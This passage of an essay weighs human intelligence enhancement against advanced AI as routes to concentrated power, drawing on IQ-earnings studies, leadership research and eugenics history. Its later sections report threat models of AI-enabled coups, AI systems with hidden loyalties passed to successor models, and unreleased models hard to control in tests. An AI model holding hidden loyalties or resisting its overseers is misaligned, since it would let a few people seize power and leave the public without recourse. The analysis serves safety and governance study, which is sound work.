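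An international ban would work better than a national one, because parents would have fewer places to go. More than 40 countries already prohibit heritable editing, but a single permissive country with good clinics could serve rich customers from all the others, and it would have a strong financial reason to stay permissive. Ordinary families in countries with bans couldn't get the procedure legally at home or afford it abroad, and their governments could hardly fund a procedure they had banned.

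## Whether higher intelligence brings power over other people

If rich families got strong enhancement first, their children would be more intelligent than other people's, but those children would have power over others only if intelligence leads to power. Supporters of enhancement also rely on this link, since brilliant people can't prevent a disaster if nobody listens to them. The best evidence comes from people who are already powerful or very intelligent.

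An intelligent person might gain power by earning a lot of money, by winning office or followers, or by inventing something that others need. Much of the evidence on money and office comes from Sweden, where the military used to test the reasoning of nearly every man at about age 18. Psychologists also interviewed the conscripts and scored them on traits such as persistence, emotional stability and willingness to take responsibility. Researchers have matched these scores with tax and employment records from decades later.

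### Earning money

More intelligent people earn more on average. *Has Cognitive Ability Become More Important for Education and the Labor Market?* compares two generations of Americans at age 29. Among people whose parents had the same social status, those who scored one standard deviation higher on cognitive tests earned about 8% more in the older generation and about 30% more in the younger one, which researchers began to survey in 1979.

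If the 30% figure held for larger differences, a gain of 7 IQ points would be associated with about 13% more income, and a gain of 30 points with about 70% more. That much extra income would make someone comfortable, but not rich enough to buy a television network or finance a political party.

Researchers disagree about whether cognitive ability keeps rising with wages among the highest earners. *The plateauing of cognitive ability among top earners* (Keuschnigg, van de Rijt and Bol, 2023) compared the cognitive test scores of 59,000 Swedish men with their later wages. Average ability rose with wages up to about €60,000 a year, then levelled off at one standard deviation above average, an IQ of about 115. The top 1% of earners scored slightly lower than the men just below them in income, despite earning twice as much, according to Linköping University (2023).

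Luck could explain this. Oikofuge's *Keuschnigg et al.: The Plateauing of Cognitive Ability Among Top Earners* describes a model by Denrell and Liu in which each success makes the next more likely, as when a lucky first job leads to a better second one. Extremely able people do well anyway, so luck adds little to their results. Moderately able people are far more common, and the luckiest of them overtake the ablest, so most people at the very top are fairly able and very lucky.

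But the plateau may be specific to the Swedish data. Terviö (2023), in *On the Shape of the Ability-Earnings Relation*, found no plateau in similar Finnish records, where average ability rose faster and faster towards the top of the earnings distribution. A larger study by Bratsberg, Rogeberg and Terviö, whose abstract appears in Marginal Revolution's *IQ matters more at the very top* (2024), found the same pattern among more than 350,000 men in each of Finland and Norway. The top 1% of earners scored a standard deviation above median earners. Terviö calls the difference between the countries a mystery, but suggests that Sweden might count business owners' income differently, or that future high earners there might have taken the test less seriously.

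Even in Finland, high ability does not guarantee very high wages. Men in the top 1% for ability were among the top 1% of all wage earners in only 11% of the years between ages 35 and 45, though that is much more often than the average man.

Running a large company gives someone more power than a high salary does. *Are CEOs born leaders?* (Adams, Keloharju and Knüpfer, 2018) covers 1.3 million Swedish men, including 26,000 who served as chief executives between 2004 and 2010. The median chief executive of a large company (assets above $1.3 billion) was more intelligent than 83% of men, which corresponds to an IQ of about 114. Fewer than a fifth of these large-company chief executives were in the top 5% of men for intelligence.

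These executives stood out more for the traits that psychologists had scored in the interview, on which the median executive scored higher than 92% of men. To predict who became a chief executive, Adams and colleagues weighted those traits at 58%, intelligence at 31% and height at 12%. By their calculation, an extra centimetre of height counted for about as much as 0.9 IQ points. A gain of 7 points from embryo selection would therefore improve someone's chances of becoming a chief executive about as much as being 8 centimetres taller.

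Good traits were far from enough to make someone chief executive of a large company. For every such chief executive, more than 100 other managers had a better combination of traits than the median one and never got such a job. These chief executives earned about 12 times as much as other people, and the three traits accounted for only about a tenth of that premium.

A person's industry can also matter more than their talent. *Since You're So Rich, You Must* (Böhm, Metzger and Strömberg, 2018) found that pay in Swedish finance rose enormously although the people working there became no more talented.

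### Winning office

Swedish politicians are more intelligent than the people they represent, but not extraordinarily so. *Who Becomes a Politician?* (Dal Bó, Finan and colleagues, 2017) uses records on more than 200,000 people who ran for national or local office between 1982 and 2010, with military test scores for the men born from 1951 to 1980. Mayors scored 0.68 standard deviations above average (about 10 IQ points), and members of parliament scored 0.84 above (about 13 points).

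In 2011, several professions with much less political power had higher cognitive scores. Both scores below are on a scale from 1 to 9, and the average man scores slightly above 5.

| Occupation | Cognitive score | Leadership score | Average earnings (kronor a year) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Municipal councillors | 5.9 | 5.8 | 379,000 |
| Mayors | 6.2 | 6.4 | 679,000 |
| Members of parliament | 6.4 | 6.6 | 802,000 |
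| Chief executives (250 or more employees) | 6.7 | 6.8 | 1,926,000 |
| Lawyers and judges | 6.8 | 6.5 | 568,000 |
| Academic economists | 7.0 | 5.9 | 530,000 |
| Doctors | 7.4 | 6.5 | 640,000 |

A gain of 15 IQ points would make an average person slightly more intelligent than the average member of parliament. These figures give no reason to think that another 35 points would win that person many more votes.

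Rich parents didn't help politicians much either. Mayors' fathers were almost exactly as well off as fathers in general, and the fathers of members of parliament were only a little better off, whereas doctors and chief executives came from noticeably richer families. This is encouraging for anyone who fears a hereditary elite, but running for office costs candidates unusually little in Sweden. Parties pay for most campaigning with public money, and the great majority of local candidates spend less than $600 on their own campaigns. A rich family could probably help a candidate more where campaigns depend on private donors.

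### Winning followers

Very intelligent people may find it harder to lead. Studies before 2017 had found a weak positive correlation, about 0.17, between measured intelligence and how effective a leader seemed. In *Can Super Smart Leaders Suffer From Too Much of a Good Thing?* (2017), Antonakis, House and Simonton tested whether the relationship turns negative at high IQs. They gave a short IQ test to 379 middle managers in 30 countries and asked the managers' subordinates, colleagues and bosses to rate their leadership. Ratings rose with IQ up to about 120 and then fell. The fall was statistically clear above 128, according to The Psychologist.

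Simonton had predicted a peak of this kind in 1985. In his theory, people won't follow someone they can't understand, and they understand a leader who is at most about one standard deviation more intelligent than they are. A leader also faces criticism from people who are more intelligent still. So

influence = share of the group who are less intelligent but can understand the leader − share who are more intelligent than the leader

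If intelligence follows a bell curve, the gap between the share of followers and the share of critics is largest for a leader 1.2 standard deviations above the group's average. About 31% of the group then count as followers and 12% as critics, a difference of 19 percentage points. For a leader with an IQ of 145 in an average group, the difference is only 2 points, because almost everyone is too far behind to follow.

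If the theory is right, enhanced people would make poor populist leaders, but they might rise to the top of organisations staffed by other enhanced people, because a group with an average IQ of 150 would do best under a leader with an IQ of about 168.

The theory probably exaggerates the problem. It assumes that very intelligent leaders won't simplify what they say because doing so might seem condescending. But many clever people explain things well, and enhanced people could write speeches for a politician whom voters find easier to understand.

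A leader can be rated poorly and still do the job well. Antonakis told the University of Lausanne that a very high IQ would be less of a problem in strategic roles, where people judge leaders mainly by results. In Simonton's research on American presidents, the most intellectually brilliant tended to perform better in office, but they had won election by the narrowest margins.

### Inventing things other people need

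Intelligence makes a bigger difference to whether someone becomes an inventor. Terviö cites a study of Finnish conscripts in which about 7% of the men with the highest score on a visual reasoning test became inventors, compared with less than 1% of those below the median.

The Study of Mathematically Precocious Youth has followed exceptionally able American children since the 1970s. *Who rises to the top?* (Kell, Lubinski and Benbow, 2013) reports on 320 of them who had scored in the top 1 in 10,000 for mathematical or verbal reasoning before age 13, equivalent to an IQ of roughly 156 or more. By age 38, 44% had doctorates, compared with about 2% of the general population, according to Vanderbilt University's *Who Rises to the Top?* (2014). About 7.5% had tenure at research-intensive universities. One had founded three companies, another had raised more than $65 million for a company, and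 one had advised a president on national policy.

*When lightning strikes twice* (Makel, 2016) reports similar results for 259 equally gifted children Duke University identified. By age 40, 37% had doctorates and 9% held patents.

Most of these remarkable careers are in universities, medicine, law and technology rather than in command of other people. Output also varied enormously among people of similar ability. Seven of the 320 people Kell and colleagues studied had won more than three-quarters of the group's research funding.

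Going from very able to extraordinarily able seems to make less difference than going from average to very able. Lubinski, Benbow and Kell (2014), in *Life paths and accomplishments of mathematically precocious males and females*, followed 1,650 people from the top 1% in mathematical reasoning for about four decades. In this group, 4.1% had tenure at a major research university and 2.3% were top executives at well-known or Fortune 500 companies. The Duke group and Kell and colleagues' group were both about a hundred times more selective, but the share with tenure at a research-intensive university was about the same in the Duke group, at 4.3%, and not quite twice as high in Kell and colleagues' group. The people in the top 1% were roughly 15 years older when researchers counted their achievements, which gave them an advantage.

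Motivation and training may make up for some of the difference in intelligence. *Tracking Exceptional Human Capital Over Two Decades* compares 380 people whom a talent search had chosen as children for test scores in the top 1 in 10,000 with 586 graduate students at America's best mathematics, engineering and physical science programmes. Universities had presumably chosen the students partly for their commitment to science. By their mid-30s the two groups were about equally successful.

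The evidence best supports invention as the route from intelligence to power. Intelligence also helps people earn money and win office, but most leaders in business and politics are clever rather than brilliant, and a very high IQ may put followers off.

Of the ways intelligence can bring power, invention gives the least direct control over other people. Employers usually own their staff's patents, and governments decide how to use weapons. In July 1945, dozens of Manhattan Project scientists signed a petition asking President Truman not to use the atomic bomb on Japan without first making the terms of surrender public, but it never reached him. Inventors have power when they control something that nobody else can copy or do without, such as a decisive weapon or the first advanced AI. A small enhanced group that built either in secret could become very powerful without having to win votes.

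### Why enhanced people might be different

Most of this research covers ordinary differences in intelligence. The Swedish scale puts the top 4% of men in one category, so a man with an IQ of 127 gets the same score as one with an IQ of 160. So the Swedish studies can't show whether the second man is more likely to run a company or a country. They also cover mostly men, although Dal Bó and colleagues found from earnings records that female politicians were at least as far above average as male ones.

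Extreme intelligence could greatly improve a person's chances of gaining power even though few powerful people have it, since it is rare in the whole population. If the most intelligent 1 in 10,000 people were 50 times as likely as everyone else to run a large company, they would still make up only about 0.5% of those companies' chief executives.

Strong enhancement could remove that scarcity, since enhancing even 1% of births could produce most of the people with IQs above 145. One per cent of American births is about 36,000 children a year. If 2.3% of them became top executives, the same share as among the people Lubinski and colleagues followed, each year's births would produce more than 800. There might not be enough posts for all of them, so they would have to compete with each other as well as displace unenhanced rivals, and today's careers are a poor guide to the outcome.

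People with similar abilities can also influence politics without planning to. Mollerstrom and Seim (2014), in *Cognitive Ability and the Demand for Redistribution*, note that more intelligent people are more likely to vote and to become leaders. They asked Swedes how much income the state should redistribute, on a scale from 0 to 100%, and matched the men's answers with their cognitive test scores from military records. Men who scored one standard deviation higher wanted 5 percentage points less redistribution, the same difference as was associated with an extra $35,000 of annual income. If the trend stayed linear, people 50 IQ points above average would want about 17 points less. They would be too few to win elections on their own, but if they held many senior posts, governments might still do less for the poor.

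However, the correlations may exaggerate what enhancement would do. Richer parents can give their children both better schooling and better connections, so some of the apparent effect of intelligence may come from family background, though this doesn't seem to explain most of the effect. Among Americans surveyed from 1979, one standard deviation of ability was associated with a 34% difference in income, which fell only to about 30% after researchers took parental status into account. Elected Swedish politicians outscored their own brothers by about 70% as much as they outscored the general population.

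But comparing brothers doesn't separate intelligence from determination or confidence. In the Swedish data, cognitive and leadership scores correlate at about 0.34, so men with high IQs also tend to have more of the traits that psychologists look for in a leader. An embryo chosen for its predicted IQ might grow into an adult with a much better memory but no extra persistence. If persistence accounts for part of intelligent people's success today, enhanced people would be less successful than people with the same IQs are now.

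### Enhanced heirs

Enhancing the children of rich parents could concentrate power, because they would have both wealth and high intelligence. At present, rich families can pass on a company more reliably than the ability to run it. In Sweden, heirs who run family companies score about half a standard deviation lower in intelligence than the chief executives of companies that no family controls. Founders who run their own companies score almost the same as heirs, so a very high IQ isn't essential for building a business. But a family that insists on promoting one of its own has few candidates, and Adams and colleagues suggest that it may have to accept a less able one.

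Half a standard deviation is 7.5 IQ points, slightly more than companies say embryo selection can add when a couple has ten embryos. So even a small gain could close much of the gap in intelligence between heirs and professional managers. Heirs would still be behind in the traits that matter more for becoming a chief executive, unless parents could select for those too.

With strong enhancement, a family that owns a business might no longer have to choose between keeping control and hiring the best person. An unenhanced outsider would find it harder to argue that the owner's daughter got the job only because of her name. A brilliant heiress could also pay for her own laboratory and keep the patents, whereas an equally brilliant child from a poor family has to persuade an employer or investor to back her ideas. If the heiress was bad at winning votes, she could fund a politician instead. Money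 and intelligence would each make up for the other's weaknesses, so the combination is more worrying than either alone.

An AI workforce would give its owner many of the same benefits without requiring the owner to be intelligent. An heir of average ability who controlled an AI company could have its systems invent products, plan strategy and write speeches that voters understood. He would also own whatever the systems invented.

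## How far a ruler could do without other people's cooperation

An heir who owned an AI workforce might need very few employees, but ruling a country has always taken many people, who can refuse to cooperate. Soldiers have to fire when ordered, clerks have to process arrest warrants, and engineers have to keep power stations running.

In December 2024 South Korea's president, Yoon Suk Yeol, declared martial law and sent troops to the parliament. Many soldiers moved slowly, their commanders didn't carry out orders to drag legislators from the building, and within three hours the legislators voted to end martial law. During the August 1991 coup attempt in Moscow, an elite KGB unit refused to storm the Russian parliament building, and the coup collapsed within a day.

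Refusal to cooperate often fails to stop a coup. According to Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), more than 200 coups succeeded between 1950 and 2010, and plotters who could keep other forces from intervening have sometimes needed only a few battalions, though they still had to win those soldiers over.

A ruler also needs other people to stay in power. In 1989 East Germany's secret police, the Stasi, had about 90,000 full-time staff and well over 100,000 informers to watch 16 million people. That autumn huge crowds marched anyway, the security forces mostly held back, and the regime fell.

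### How AI could replace people who might refuse

*AI-Enabled Coups*, by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, focuses on AI that beats top human experts at strategy, persuasion and hacking, and that can also control robots. It argues that such AI could free a leader from depending on other people in three ways.

A leader's simplest option would be to replace staff with AI systems that openly obey him. In one of Forethought's scenarios, a popular president puts AI into every part of the executive branch and insists that it follow his directives, with minimal checks on their legality. Officials resign in protest, but the AI does their work. In another, a country facing a dangerous rival rushes to deploy military robots trained to follow both the law and the head of state, without settling what they should do when the two conflict. A leader who seized power this way could later replace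 his own supporters, so even his closest allies would lose their leverage over him.

AI systems could also have a hidden loyalty, appearing to serve the public while working for someone else, most likely an executive at the company that built them. In 2025 this would have been very hard to arrange. Researchers could train models to deceive users, but the deception was easy to discover, and it took so much technical work that colleagues would probably have noticed. If AI did that work, there might be no human colleagues to notice. A hidden loyalty could also pass from one generation of AI to the next, since each would help build its successor, and eventually reach the systems a government uses.

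Finally, a few people could keep the strongest AI to themselves, which would be dangerous even if the army and the civil service used no AI. The Manhattan Project employed 130,000 people at its peak, according to 80,000 Hours. Leaders of projects that large have normally had to persuade their workers that the project was at least acceptable. Forethought thinks a leading company might be able to run millions or even billions of human-level AI workers by 2030. An executive with private use of one million of them would have nearly eight times the Manhattan Project's workforce without needing to persuade anyone.

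These dangers make each other worse. Auditors might miss a hidden loyalty in the company's AI if their own AI is weaker, and a president with the best political adviser in the country would find it easier to get obedient systems into the army.

No army can yet do without soldiers, but replacing even some of the people a ruler relies on would matter. Software that read every message in a country could do much of the Stasi's work, even if the police were still human. The ruler would then depend on fewer people and could afford to pay each of them more.

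### Governments that no longer need their citizens

People could also lose their influence slowly, without a coup. Drago and Laine (2025), in *The Intelligence Curse*, argue that governments and companies look after ordinary people for two reasons: people make money for them, and people can threaten their hold on power. AI could remove the first reason as follows:

1. Most governments depend on taxing a productive population, so they gain from good schools, roads and courts.
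2. If AI did most of the work, governments would get most of their money from a few AI companies and the businesses that used them.
3. Spending on citizens would then bring in little extra revenue.
4. Citizens without wages would also have less to bargain with, so they would find it harder to make the government spend on them anyway.

Drago and Laine compare governments that come to depend on AI with those that depend on oil. In 2022, company taxes provided 11.5% of the average rich country's government revenue, while oil provides about 30% in Norway and 75% in Saudi Arabia. Drago and Laine suggest that the "intelligence curse" will have taken hold when other governments start to rely on AI for revenue as these two rely on oil. They expect it to be stronger than the oil curse, because oil runs out and the oil industry still needs people to run it.

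Oil states treat their people very differently, though. Drago and Laine quote the political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog, who compare Oman with Equatorial Guinea. Both were very poor in the 1970s, each had a single autocrat for decades, and both later received slightly more than $8,000 a year per person from natural resources. Oman expanded its public services, and child mortality fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea the president's circle kept the money, and infant mortality was still 109 per thousand in 2010.

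Eibl and Hertog argue that rulers spend on their people when their own survival depends on it. Oman's sultan took power in 1970 during an armed rebellion. If fear of rebellion made him generous, then AI that could detect and crush rebellions would remove the second reason for looking after people as well as the first.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) applies the same reasoning to soldiers, police and courts. A government can't antagonise its security forces or their families too much, because the forces might overthrow it or stand aside while others did. Human officials also use their own judgement when applying the law. Governments would give up these checks one at a time, each for a sensible reason, such as cheaper administration or keeping up with a rival country's army. Elections might continue, but ministers would rely on AI to draft and explain laws, and voters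 would struggle to follow what the government was doing.

Kulveit and colleagues worry that AI systems could leave nobody in control, by making so many decisions so fast that even the people nominally in charge couldn't direct them. That would be a disaster for human influence, but it isn't the same as a dictatorship, and a remedy for one might not help with the other. For example, making AI more obedient to ministers would reduce the risk that nobody is in control, but it would make a power grab easier.

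The economic argument seems weaker than the argument about force. Pensioners mostly don't work, yet governments in rich countries spend a great deal on them, partly because they vote. Norway was already a stable democracy when it found large amounts of oil in 1969, and it remained one. People without jobs could likewise vote themselves an income from AI profits, if the losers of the election gave up power. Whether the losers would have to depends on who controls the police and the army, and on whether those forces are still made up of people.

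### Whether a ruler could raise loyal geniuses

If a ruler could greatly enhance human intelligence but had no advanced AI, his most obvious plan would be to raise a class of brilliant officials loyal only to him.

Genes can't make anyone loyal to a particular person. At most, a clinic might select embryos for general traits such as agreeableness, and genetic scores predict personality less well than IQ. The ruler would have to rely mainly on upbringing, which rulers have tried before. The sultans of medieval Egypt bought enslaved boys from distant countries and trained them as soldiers, called Mamluks, who had no local families to compete for their loyalty. In 1250 Mamluks killed the sultan, and they then ruled Egypt for more than 250 years. The Ottoman sultans took boys from Christian families, converted them to Islam and trained many of them for an elite infantry corps, the Janissaries.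 In 1622 the Janissaries overthrew Osman II, who had been thinking of replacing them, and he was killed.

Both corps served their rulers well for long periods, so raising children for loyalty can work. But a ruler who depends on a capable, close-knit group gives it the means to remove him, and enhanced officials would probably be better than the Janissaries at noticing this. A ruler who suspected them couldn't retrain them quickly, as a company can retrain a model, and would have to wait about twenty years for replacements. Implants that ran on the ruler's software would be a frightening exception.

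A hidden loyalty would be difficult to maintain as well. If each person who knows a secret has an independent chance p of revealing it, the chance that n people all keep it is

(1 − p)^n

If each person has a 1% chance of betraying a secret, a group of 20 has an 82% chance of keeping it, a group of 100 has a 37% chance, and a group of 1,000 has about a 1 in 23,000 chance. Members of a tight group don't decide independently, so real conspirators might do better. Copies of one AI model could do better still. If one copy would keep a secret, another in the same situation probably would too, so a plot could grow from a hundred copies to a million without becoming much riskier. Auditors would have advantages too, because they can examine a model's internal workings and run the same test on it thousands of times, which they can't do with a civil servant.

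Keeping enhancement for one group is the most realistic of the three dangers. A dictator could close private clinics and offer the best methods only to families in the ruling party. Keeping the technology from other countries would be harder. In the discussion beneath his essay *The principle of genomic liberty*, Benson-Tilsen argues that it would be much harder to embargo than advanced computer chips, because scientists in several countries do most of the research and publish it. He adds that everyone would learn at about the same time how the first enhanced children turned out, so other countries would know the technology was worth copying. Its spread to other countries wouldn't help citizens whose own government kept them out of the clinics.

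Even then, the ruler would have to wait a long time for results. From the mid-1930s the SS, the Nazi party's elite force, ran the Lebensborn maternity homes for mothers it considered racially valuable. The oldest children born in them were about nine when the regime fell. A dictator who started a programme at 55 would be in his late seventies before the first people it produced had jobs. Such a programme would be more useful to a party or dynasty that expected to rule for a century.

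Enhanced people couldn't free a ruler from needing everyone else's cooperation. A small enhanced class might design better weapons or a more efficient tax system, but somebody would still have to drive the lorries, patrol the streets and pay the taxes. The country would need its unenhanced citizens' work for as long as machines couldn't do it. If the enhanced group built those machines, the danger would come from AI.

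### State programmes and genomic liberty

Governments, including democratic ones, have interfered in reproduction before. American states sterilised more than 60,000 people in the twentieth century under eugenic laws, which aimed to improve the population's heredity. Nazi Germany sterilised about 400,000. Officials mostly used these programmes to stop people they looked down on from having children.

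Singapore tried to influence which women had more children. In 1983 its prime minister, Lee Kuan Yew, complained that educated women were having too few children, which he believed would make the population less talented. In 1984 the government gave graduate mothers with at least three children priority in choosing primary schools, and offered poorly educated women S$10,000 to be sterilised after one or two children. Many people, including graduates, were furious. The ruling party's share of the vote fell by about 13 percentage points that December, though voters had other complaints too. The government dropped the school scheme in 1985.

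A dictatorship's subjects couldn't punish their government the way Singapore's voters could. A state that funded embryo selection could also act more subtly than Lee did, by deciding which traits its clinics selected for.

To protect against this, Benson-Tilsen proposes in *The principle of genomic liberty* that parents should have a right against the state to choose their children's genomes, much as Americans have a right to free speech. Parents would have an especially strong right to leave their children's genes alone, so a government couldn't force anyone to use the technology.

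The right would have exceptions, some of which bear directly on power. A government could ban genetic choices that made a child "supranormally obedient", to the point of being unable to say anything without permission. Benson-Tilsen argues for this exception because society can learn which choices were mistakes only if the children can grow up and complain about them. The right belongs to parents, not states, so if a government made children itself, for example to produce "supersoldiers", international bodies could restrict this as much as they liked without violating the right.

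This principle is a good answer to the fear of a state breeding programme, at least where courts can restrain the state, but a dictator could ignore it. It also protects less against private groups. Parents would have a strong right to pass on their own traits, and Benson-Tilsen's examples of such traits include being politically conservative, politically liberal or God-fearing. If every family in an authoritarian movement selected embryos for whatever temperament its members shared, the principle would protect each family's choice even if the combined result worried everyone else, though the children could still rebel.

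The principle's greatest weakness is unequal access, since people can have a right to be left alone and still be unable to afford IVF. One reader objected that the principle would justify a world in which citizens of rich countries had "substantially superior children", and that the resulting resentment would make international cooperation on AI harder. Benson-Tilsen replied that unequal access "would almost certainly happen to a significant extent". He hopes the technology will become cheap, and wants a companion right to use it, which he calls genomic emancipation.

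The two rights conflict, because public funding gives a government influence over what clinics offer. A country would probably need both, along with courts to stop the body that funds the clinics from choosing the embryos.

### Who controls the strongest AI now

A small number of people already control frontier AI. Anthropic's October 2026 filing to sell shares to the public shows unusually clearly who decides what at one leading company.

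Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes two special shares, neither of which carries a right to profits. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of trustees with no financial stake in the company, holds one and uses it to elect a majority of the board. A company owned by the seven co-founders holds the other, which has 50.1% of the votes on matters that go to shareholders generally.

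The public's shares can never carry more than 49.9% of those votes. So any four of the seven founders can decide nearly every shareholder vote, apart from electing the trust's directors. *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) quotes the filing's warning that public shareholders "generally will not be able to affect the outcome of any matter". If no majority of the founders agrees, their share's votes follow the public's. The arrangement ends once the number of founders still at the company has been below three for 90 days.

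The trust is meant to check the founders. In October it had four trustees, including Ben Bernanke, the former chairman of the Federal Reserve, and a fifth seat was empty. Mowshowitz (2026) concludes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the founders will largely run the company indefinitely, because they and the employees can together overrule the trust. This arrangement would still offer some protection, because a founder who wanted to misuse the company's AI would need either the trust's consent or a lot of help from colleagues and staff.

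Founders also control companies other than Anthropic. Lichtenberg reports that 15 of the 31 technology companies that went public in the United States in 2025 had more than one class of share. But most of those companies don't make anything that could replace an army's planners.

AI companies also decide who can use their best models. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, reported for Axios that both companies have unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones. More than two dozen sources told her that the models had been difficult or impossible to control in some internal tests. Employees were debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only, and some thought the companies should stop training new ones.

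Keeping dangerous models inside the company would create the exclusive access that Forethought fears, because a few executives and engineers would have abilities that no customer, journalist or legislator could use or test. Keeping models internal may well still be cautious when the danger is hacking or weapons research. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", and OpenAI said its new safety requirements could slow releases.

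As a compromise, Forethought suggests sharing such models with several groups that can watch each other. Outside auditors, government safety institutes and representatives of both the executive and the legislature would get access to dangerous abilities, and several bodies would monitor how those abilities were used. AI that is good at general strategy should usually go to the public, since it does the most harm when only one side has it.

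The article is also evidence that human cooperation still matters inside these companies. The public knows about the dispute because employees talked to a reporter. If AI systems did those employees' jobs, an executive could keep the same facts secret much more easily.

### Rivals, laws and AI that refuses

One reason for optimism is that no company has a monopoly on advanced AI, and open-weight models are not far behind the leading models. Forethought accepts that a small group would find it hard to take over a country if everyone had similar AI. It recommends that armies buy AI systems from several independent companies, so that a hidden loyalty in one company's products wouldn't be enough for a coup.

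Competition gives less protection against a head of state. A president who controlled the army could command systems from five suppliers as easily as from one, if all five were built to obey him. Governments might also merge the leading projects, citing national security. Forethought advises against this unless it's necessary to reduce other risks, because outsiders would have no comparable AI to check the merged project's work. Competition also gives every company and army a reason to replace people quickly, before anyone has worked out what checks those people provided.

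Laws could preserve some of these checks. Forethought proposes that no single person should direct enough military AI to stage a coup. Large operations could require approval from several officials, or go through human officers who each controlled a small group of machines. A more tentative idea is to forbid autonomous weapons from firing on a country's own citizens, so that any uprising would be left to human soldiers, who could refuse to act.

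A determined leader might repeal such laws on the way to taking power. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar answer that many people who would seize an easy opportunity wouldn't work to create one. They add that powerful people have a selfish reason to support limits now, when nobody yet knows who will be in a position to stage a coup. For example, a general who wants to rule might still prefer strong safeguards to the risk of living under a rival.

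One safeguard is to train AI models to refuse illegitimate orders. Companies could train them to follow the law and to refuse to help with a coup or put hidden loyalties into other models. If this worked, it might protect better than human conscience does. A plotter can bribe some soldiers and frighten others, but if one copy of a well-trained model refused an order, nearly all the other copies would too.

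The same uniformity makes the protection fragile, because one round of retraining could remove it from every copy. AI companies also keep versions without most safeguards for research. Forethought therefore recommends that companies limit who can use or alter these versions, log that activity and require several people's approval, with rules that bind even the chief executive. These controls still depend on human cooperation, but from perhaps a few dozen engineers and auditors instead of hundreds of thousands of soldiers.

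Some orders would also be hard to judge. In a constitutional crisis, a president and a parliament may each insist that the other is breaking the law, and a clever leader could prepare a legal argument to persuade military AI. Human soldiers face the same problem, and in Seoul it helped that many of them hesitated. Engineers could design military AI to take no action against a country's own institutions until a court had decided who was right. Armies might accept this for robots that guarded a parliament, but a country that feared invasion would be reluctant to buy weapons that had to wait for a court ruling.

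## Whether enhanced people would be safer than AI in their aims

An army could trust AI to refuse unlawful orders only if the AI reliably pursued the aims its makers intended, and no company can yet promise that. Supporters of enhancement think enhanced people would be safer because they would have human brains and human childhoods, and because other people have a lifetime's practice at judging human beings.

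### The claim that humans come "pre-aligned"

Yudkowsky and Soares call humans "pre-aligned" partly because people share basic motives. They add on If Anyone Builds It that people can usually follow one another's reasoning and have some chance of telling who is kind and who is "somewhat sociopathic". They think AI lacks these advantages, since a system trained to sound human could have motives no human has and reach its decisions in ways nobody can follow.

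If Anyone Builds It makes this claim only for modest enhancement, one or two steps beyond Einstein. It also attaches three conditions: the people should be visibly altruistic from the start, their intelligence should rise slowly, and they should work in an institution with good incentives.

Those conditions suit adults much better than embryos. Nobody can tell whether an embryo will be altruistic, and germline methods make the whole enhancement before birth. A research institute could wait for enhanced children to grow up and then hire only the most altruistic, which might be enough for a small team working on alignment. But the people it turned away could still enter politics or run companies.

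Judging character also gets harder when the other person is much cleverer. In *HIA and X-risk part 2*, Benson-Tilsen worries that society might struggle to teach enhanced people its values and to notice when they were lying or overconfident. Even without enhancement, Bernard Madoff deceived rich investors and American regulators for many years.

Beren (2025), in *The Biosingularity Alignment Problem Seems Harder than AI Alignment*, argues that enhanced people would be harder to align than AI. People have strong drives for power, pleasure and status. Clever sociopaths can behave well while planning a betrayal, and people who seem decent often get worse once they have money or power. Some humans are already known to have these faults, which AI researchers worry a machine might develop.

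Beren also denies that humans have special access to good values. Ideals such as selflessness spread mostly through language and culture, often despite people's selfish instincts. A language model can therefore learn them from text, and today's models seem to understand morality well.

Understanding morality is different from caring about it, though. A swindler may use a perfect understanding of honesty to seem honest. Most people treat family, friends and even strangers decently when nobody is checking, which is good evidence that they do care. It's much harder to tell whether a model behaves well because it has good aims or because its training rewarded it for passing tests.

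Yudkowsky and Soares are probably right about the average person with an extra 30 to 50 IQ points, who would have no obvious reason to stop loving their children. Their claim is weaker for the exceptions, since every dictator has had a human brain and a human childhood.

### How each route could change a person's values

Apart from putting brain emulation last, Benson-Tilsen doesn't rank the routes by their risk of value drift, but his descriptions of how they work suggest an order, from the least risky to the most:

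| Route | What it leaves alone | How values could change |
|---|---|---|
| Embryo selection | The child is one the couple could have had anyway | Slightly, if variants linked to IQ also affect temperament |
| Strong germline methods | Normal brain development and upbringing | Many variants together push the brain beyond anything researchers have observed |
| Gene editing in adults | Memories, relationships and a character that others know | Edits alter brain cells that are already in use, and may damage some |
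| Brain interfaces | Most of the existing brain | New connections change how the brain works, and a supplier may control the software |
| Brain emulation | Only what engineers manage to copy | Whatever they copy badly |

The middle of this order is debatable. An adult who volunteers for gene editing has a record that others can check, which a child from a strong germline method lacks. But the child's brain would develop normally with its new genes from the beginning, whereas the adult's would have to adjust to them.

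Emulation comes last because it has to build a brain from nothing, while the other routes all modify a working human one. According to *Overview of strong human intelligence amplification methods*, the structures beneath the brain's outer layer, the cortex, do a lot to shape what a person values. They are also more varied than the cortex, so scientists would need to learn much more to model them accurately. A company in a hurry might copy the cortex well and the rest crudely, producing an emulation that could be excellent at mathematics but have distorted fears and affections.

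The genetic links with autism and anorexia that Karavani and colleagues warned about are weak evidence about enhanced people's aims, since neither condition makes someone want to rule others. Data on callousness or dishonesty would be more useful, but people with these traits may not describe themselves accurately in surveys.

Even good data on ordinary people might not predict the effects of strong enhancement. Beren points out that very few people have extreme values of any trait, however many people researchers study. A variant that slightly reduces sympathy in ordinary people might have a quite different effect when combined with hundreds of other variants.

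Benson-Tilsen hopes that parents could also choose genes that made a child "exceptionally healthy and sane". That might offset some of the risk, but it would require genetic scores that predict sanity well, and agreement about what sanity is.

### The argument for moral enhancement

In 2008 the philosophers Ingmar Persson and Julian Savulescu argued that making people cleverer could be disastrous unless they also became better. By moral enhancement they mean strengthening people's altruism and sense of justice, with genetic or other biological methods as well as education. Their argument goes like this:

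1. It is much easier to do great harm than to do an equal amount of good.
2. Scientific progress gives more and more people the power to kill millions, and cognitive enhancement would speed up that progress.
3. In a population of billions, a few people will be wicked enough to use this power unless moral enhancement becomes very widespread.
4. Moral enhancement on that scale isn't possible now and won't be soon.
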